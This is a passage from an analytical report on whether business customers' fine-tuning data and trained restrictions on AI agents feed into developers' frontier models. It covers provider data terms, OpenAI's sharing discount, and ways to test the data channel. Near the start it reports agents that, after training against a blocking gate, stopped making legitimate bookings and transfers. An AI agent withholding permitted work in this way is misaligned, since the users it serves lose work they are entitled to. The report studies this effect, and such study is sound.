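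Yu tested a similar combination, using a software gate's decisions to train an agent and then leaving the gate in place. The gate intervened in 39.2% of runs before training and 8.8% afterwards. The gate alone had already stopped the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 35.5% to 32.2%. A well-trained agent should lose less work to the gate because it makes fewer calls that the gate has to refuse.

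A drop in blocked calls can also mean the agent has stopped doing its job, as when Yu's travel agent stopped making bookings. In the banking tests, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs after training.

The gate itself was partly responsible. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs that it marked as violations, it had rejected the action the user requested. Yu recommends running the agent's ordinary work through the gate before training to find legitimate actions that the gate rejects. If the retailer's software wrongly counted a cancelled refund towards the £500 total, for example, this check would reveal the error before the agent learned to avoid customers with cancelled refunds.

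Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking an agent partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. The refund agent might book a van to collect the sofa and then be blocked from paying the £800, leaving the shopper with neither sofa nor money. The retailer should have the software check the amount before the agent books the van.

The retailer can build the limit and the log first and put the managers' guidance for doubtful cases in the instructions. After a month, it can use the log to work out how often staff disagree with the agent and how much those mistakes cost. If the loss is £2,000 a month instead of £21,000, training may not be worth the cost of repeating it for every new base model.

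## Whether customers' training reaches frontier training runs

By default, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't train their general models on customers' fine-tuning data. But OpenAI has offered a discount to customers who share that data, and told them the data can help improve future models. A buyer's restriction could therefore reach a frontier training run, although the companies that would want restrictions are probably the least likely to take the offer.

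Besides using customers' data, a developer could copy their changed weights into its general model, learn from customers what to train next, or improve its own training methods by running customers' training jobs.

### Weights

Suppose a developer wanted to add the retailer's refund restriction to the model that everyone uses. If the retailer had trained a LoRA adapter, BA, the developer could release W + BA as the new general model. It could also combine the updates of many customers:

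W_new = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …

Each λ sets how much of one customer's update to include. If the developer averaged the updates of 1,000 customers, each λ would be 0.001, and the tendency to refer large refunds would probably disappear. It might survive with a much larger λ, but then a furniture shop's agent would refer every refund on a £600 table, even though the shop never asked for that rule.

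An adapter works only with its own base model, so the developer would also have to start its next frontier training run from the merged model for the retailer's change to carry over.

The providers' terms are also hard to reconcile with merging a customer's update into the shared model. Microsoft says that a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer whose data produced it, and that the customer can delete it at any time. Neither would be true if part of the update were in everyone's model. AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* says that tuning a model on Bedrock creates a private copy for the customer.

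Developers have their own reason not to merge a customer's update into a general model. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data in their answers. If a bank's update were merged, the bank's competitors might be able to extract pieces of its customer records.

None of these terms describes a step that feeds a customer's update back into the base model. A large partner could negotiate such a step privately, and the published terms wouldn't show it.

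Customers of Amazon's Nova Forge start from a saved checkpoint and train their own copy of the model. Amazon trains its copy separately, and nothing a customer does changes it. Amazon's marketing can give a different impression. VentureBeat quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, asking what would happen if customers could "integrate your data at the right time during the training of a frontier model", though he went on to describe the result as a proprietary model for that customer alone. At launch, customers could build only on Nova 2 Lite, not on Nova 2 Pro, which AWS called its most intelligent reasoning model.

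### Data

If a customer's training cases reached a developer's own training team, the developer could train its next model on them directly. These are the default terms:

| Provider | Default use of fine-tuning data | What the customer can permit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does not train its general models on it | Sharing, through a setting that an organisation's owner controls |
| Microsoft | Does not train foundation models on it or give OpenAI access to it | Other uses, with the customer's "permission or instruction" |
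| Amazon Bedrock | Uses it only for the customer's own fine-tuning, and does not keep it afterwards | No sharing option in these terms |

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained its models on API customers' data. Microsoft's Azure security writers say it is "one very common misconception" that Microsoft trains shared models on customer data.

Even with these defaults, people at the provider may be able to see some customer data. OpenAI generally keeps logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. At Microsoft, authorised employees may read conversations flagged by its abuse monitoring, unless the customer has approval to turn this off. Neither process trains a model, but a buyer with very sensitive material may object to both.

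The arrangement is more secure when one company develops the model and another hosts it. On Bedrock, AWS copies each outside developer's software into accounts that the developer can't access, so the developer can't see customers' prompts, answers or logs. If the retailer trained a restriction into one of Anthropic's models there, Anthropic couldn't see the refund conversations.

Amazon's Nova models and Microsoft's own models in Frontier Tuning don't have this separation, because the company that develops them also hosts them. The customer relies on that company to keep its promise internally. Microsoft warns that preview features on Azure may have different privacy practices, so a company in Frontier Tuning's private preview should get its data terms in writing.

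### OpenAI's discount for sharing

OpenAI made the clearest offer to take customers' data. Sharma's *Fine-tuning updates* announced the general release of reinforcement fine-tuning to developers in May 2025 and offered a 50% discount to those who shared their datasets, "which can help improve future OpenAI models".

The owner of the customer's organisation must switch on sharing before creating the job, and can do so for all projects or only some. The job's record then has the field "shared_with_openai" set to true. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says the company uses shared data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality, and inform the evaluation and training of future models.

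According to OpenAI's help page, the discount applies to running the finished model, although the page no longer gives a percentage. Techzine mentioned the discount in a paragraph about the training price of $100 an hour, which might wrongly suggest that customers got half off training.

This greatly affects how much OpenAI was paying for the data. Suppose the retailer trained for ten hours, then ran its variant for 17 months at a full price of $2,000 a month. Half off training would have saved it $500, while half off running the model would have saved $17,000. OpenAI also ran shared evaluations for free, up to seven times a week.

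OpenAI had been looking for datasets since the preview of RFT. Elets News Network's *OpenAI Kicks Off Day 2 of “12 Days of OpenAI”* (2024) reported that organisations willing to share theirs would help improve model performance further. The report doesn't describe sharing as a condition of joining the preview, so sharing seems to have been optional.

Interconnects explained at the time why this data could be so useful. The best guess was that OpenAI had trained its o1 reasoning models mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that a lack of variety in those problems limited the models. Each RFT customer would bring problems from its own field and a way to grade the answers. OpenAI could then train a better model on them, attract more customers, and collect more problems.

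Even small datasets could add up. If 1,000 customers each shared 300 problems, OpenAI would have 300,000, many of them in fields where its own staff would struggle to write good ones.

This is still speculation about what OpenAI might do. In its statements, OpenAI said what it wanted the data for, but it didn't name any released model trained on it.

OpenAI also has less opportunity now to use customers' reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) data in its frontier training runs. Since o4-mini shut down, OpenAI's direct customers have had no model to use RFT on. Companies that still use RFT on OpenAI's models do so through Microsoft, where OpenAI can't see their data. OpenAI may still have the datasets that customers shared earlier.

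### What a general model could learn from a refund rule

A developer couldn't simply add the retailer's cases to a frontier training run, because other companies have different rules. Suppose three retailers, with refund limits of £200, £300 and £500, each share the same number of cases with the developer. None of the conversations mentions the limit, because each company wants its rule in the weights.

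For a £400 refund, two of the graders reward a referral and the third rewards payment. A model that always refers earns an average reward of 2/3, while one that always pays earns 1/3, so training favours referral. For a £250 refund, only one grader rewards a referral, so training favours payment. The general model would move towards a limit of about £300. The retailer with the £500 rule would have helped to train a model that refers refunds the retailer wants paid.

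The developer could solve this by writing each company's limit into the instructions for its cases. The correct answer would then depend on the stated limit, and a model that read it properly could score 1 every time. The model would learn to obey whatever limit a business gives it, rather than a fixed limit of £500.

Such a model would be very useful to cautious buyers. But to them it would just seem better at following instructions, and they would still have to state their limits. The retailer's contribution would be nearly impossible to trace.

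### Does confidentiality close the data channel?

A bank that wants restrictions usually has sensitive data, and its most realistic training cases come from conversations with its own customers. The caution that makes it want restrictions also keeps those cases out of the data it shares with OpenAI. OpenAI tells companies that share data to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, and to confirm that they have permission to share the rest. Accounts with "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data, can't turn on sharing.

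In OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the fictional company Copernicus promises in its security policy that "conversations and other customer data are never used for model training". A real company that made this promise couldn't share its chat logs with OpenAI, and probably couldn't train its own custom model on them either.

This would skew whatever data OpenAI received. Suppose 20 of 100 customers are especially cautious, and one of them shares its data, while 20 of the other 80 share theirs. Cautious companies would be 20% of customers but only about 5% of those sharing data (1 of 21). A general model trained on the shared data would mostly learn what the less cautious companies wanted.

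However, a restriction doesn't have to be confidential. Plenty of shops already tell customers that a manager has to approve large refunds. The retailer could invent 400 refund conversations and share those, while keeping its real logs in a separate project with sharing switched off. This would reveal which tricks the retailer has prepared for, such as a shopper claiming to be a member of staff, but it could leave out the most sensitive ones.

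A customer would need to be sure before sharing its cases. OpenAI lets customers switch sharing off at any time, but a model that has already trained on the cases would keep what it learned.

Confidentiality therefore makes cautious buyers' data much less likely to reach frontier training, though it still could. OpenAI has also run a separate programme, Data Partnerships, for organisations that want to contribute to its models. It asked for large-scale datasets that "reflect human society", so a few hundred refund cases would be a poor fit.

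### What developers learn about demand

A developer can learn what its customers want without training on their data. Suppose an insurer helps OpenAI write a test of 500 requests, 100 of which the model should refer to a person. A new model answers the other 400 correctly but refers only 70 of the 100, so it scores 94% overall. Anyone who checks the referral cases separately will see that it missed 30 of them. OpenAI's staff could then write thousands of their own referral cases for the next training run. They would not train on the insurer's requests, because that would spoil the test.

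In April 2025, OpenAI announced the Pioneers Program, which could have worked like this (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's researchers would work intensively with companies in fields such as law, finance, insurance, healthcare and accounting to design evaluations for each field. These evaluations were meant to "guide model development", and OpenAI would later publish them. OpenAI would also help each company train RFT models for its three most important uses.

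This is the best evidence that a customisation programme was meant to affect the developer's general models. But the announcement describes a plan and doesn't show that any frontier training run changed as a result. It also promises evaluations of "what good looks like" in each field, but doesn't mention restrictions. If the insurer's test rewarded only correct answers about policies, OpenAI would not learn from it when a model should stop and ask a person.

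Publishing the tests could spread the influence beyond OpenAI, because any developer could try to score better on them. An insurer that got a widely used test to include whether a model refers disputed claims to a person might affect more models than it could by training its own variant.

Microsoft learns about demand through the engineers it sends to Frontier Tuning customers. The early customers include the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes and the consultancy McKinsey. In its announcement, Microsoft says it sees a "consistent" pattern across these projects, in which the work is better and more predictable when the system learns how the organisation operates. So Microsoft is drawing general lessons across its customers' projects, at least for its marketing, but it doesn't say that those lessons reach the people who train its general models.

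Engineers very likely pass on some of what they learn from customers' training. An engineer who has spent three months keeping a bank's agent from approving transfers could, without sharing any confidential documents, tell a colleague that the model is bad at stopping. A contract might forbid that too, but the ban would be hard to enforce.

By contrast, Microsoft can learn very little from its safety tests of customers' fine-tuned models. It logs only whether each model may be deployed.

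### Methods

OpenAI has given customers access to the training methods it uses on its own models. In the company's December 2024 presentation, its head of research said RFT used the reinforcement learning algorithms that had taken OpenAI's models from advanced high-school level to expert PhD level. Interconnects quotes John Allard, of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, saying customers would get the "same training algorithms and infra we use to create our o1 models".

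Amazon's own retail arm has likewise used the kind of early-checkpoint training that AWS sells to customers.

Customers' use could also improve the training methods. According to secondhand reports in Interconnects, AI laboratories once started several copies of a large reinforcement learning run and kept only those that didn't crash. A company can't sell a service that unreliable, so OpenAI must have made its software more reliable before it let customers bring their own data and graders. Any improvement to shared software would also help OpenAI's own runs.

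Customers also probably run many more jobs than a developer's own researchers do. Suppose a software fault ruins one job in 500. The chance that it appears at least once is about 4% in 20 large runs by OpenAI (1 − 0.998²⁰) and about 98% in 2,000 customer jobs. If a customer's job exposed the fault first, OpenAI could fix it before it damaged an expensive run.

These figures are invented, and the documented feedback is more modest. Elets reports that companies in the RFT preview would try the service on their tasks and suggest improvements before its public launch. That is evidence that customers helped improve the product. The claim that any of those improvements reached a frontier training run is an inference from Allard's remark that RFT and frontier training runs share software.

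Even if customers' training software were used in frontier training runs, their restrictions would not be included, because the software that trains an agent to refer an £800 refund for approval works just as well with a grader that rewards paying it.

### The case that customers shape frontier training

OpenAI gave up revenue to get customers' data, which is stronger evidence that it wanted the data than a line in a privacy policy. The data suited its own training methods because it consisted of problems, in many cases with the correct answers. OpenAI also planned to have its researchers write tests with customers to guide model development.

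OpenAI might have learned from its fine-tuning customers where its general models were weak and then fixed those weaknesses in the next generation. This would be consistent with its stated reason for closing the fine-tuning service, that newer models follow instructions better.

OpenAI would have wanted those improvements anyway, because every chatbot user wants it to follow instructions, and millions complain when it doesn't. OpenAI also collects data from ordinary use. Eligible organisations that share their prompts and answers can get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, though the offer excludes fine-tuned models. If a newer model follows payment limits better, its developer could have learned how to train that from many sources other than a retailer's RFT job.

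### The case that customisation relieves the pressure

Customers often want opposite things from a general model. Suppose 2% of a developer's customers want it to be much stricter about payments, 3% want it to be looser, and the other 95% are content. Changing the main model for the 2% would annoy nearly everyone else. If the developer instead sells the 2% a way to train their own variants, it can keep their business without changing the model for other customers.

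Anthropic's Claude Gov models and Amazon's adapter for loosening Nova's content moderation both fit this account. In each case, the developer met an important customer's request in a separate model. Both customers wanted fewer refusals, but a developer could handle a request for more refusals the same way.

This could leave less cautious companies worse off. Imagine 50 banks that all find a model too willing to approve transfers. If they can't train it themselves, they complain until the developer fixes the general model, and a small building society that never asked for the fix benefits too. If each bank trains its own variant, the complaints stop, and the building society, which can't afford a training project, keeps using a model that approves too many transfers.

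Customers can also solve their problem privately without training, which weakens this account. A bank that writes better instructions or puts a check on the transfer tool also has less reason to complain to the developer. These options are cheaper than training, so they have probably relieved developers of more pressure than fine-tuning has.

OpenAI's closure of its service also fits poorly with the theory. If custom variants let OpenAI avoid changing its main model, it would have had a reason to keep selling them. Perhaps too few customers used them for that to matter, or perhaps the general model had already improved enough to satisfy most customers.

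Customers' training has plausibly had some influence on general models in skills such as tax analysis or contract review. The evidence weakly suggests that customers' restrictions have not had such an influence. No published customer project has trained in the kind of restriction the retailer wants, and companies with such projects would be unlikely to share their data.

### Observations that would settle it

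Both accounts predict that general models will get better at following a company's rules, so that improvement alone can't distinguish them. More specific evidence could:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A developer credits customers' graders or shared datasets in the training of a released model | Customers influence frontier training |
| A system card, the safety report that developers publish with a model, describes restrictions that came from customers | Customers' restrictions in particular have an influence |
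| A model improves faster in fields where customers helped to write the tests | Knowledge of demand has an influence |
| A developer offers strict variants to several banks and leaves the same fault in its general model | Customisation relieves the pressure |
| After a developer stops offering customisation, it adds the limits that customers used to train | Customisation had been relieving the pressure |

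Suppose OpenAI writes tests with insurers but not with shipping companies, and its current model scores 60% on each of two similar tests by outsiders, one in each field. If the next model scores 80% on insurance and 72% on shipping, the work with insurers could explain the extra eight points. But OpenAI might have chosen insurance because it already planned to improve there. The outsiders would also have to keep their questions private so that OpenAI couldn't train the model on them.

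A customer could test the data channel directly. Before sharing a dataset, the retailer could invent a product, the Aldmere lamp, and a rule that its refunds need the code 481907. It would include the rule in 200 of the shared cases and keep it out of everything else. When OpenAI released a new general model, the retailer would ask it for the code 100 times. Random guessing would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of producing the code in those 100 attempts, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that OpenAI had trained on the shared data. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because OpenAI might have used the cases only for evaluation, or the model might have trained on them without memorising the code.

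The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service also creates a natural experiment. From January 2027, OpenAI's customers will have to get stricter behaviour from its general models or from software around them, while Amazon and Microsoft will still sell training. If customisation has reduced the pressure on developers to make their general models easier to restrict, OpenAI should add more ways for businesses to restrict its models than Amazon and Microsoft do. The comparison would be rough, because the three companies differ in many other ways and OpenAI has other reasons to add such controls. The evidence would be more convincing if the new controls matched restrictions that customers had previously trained and OpenAI said so.
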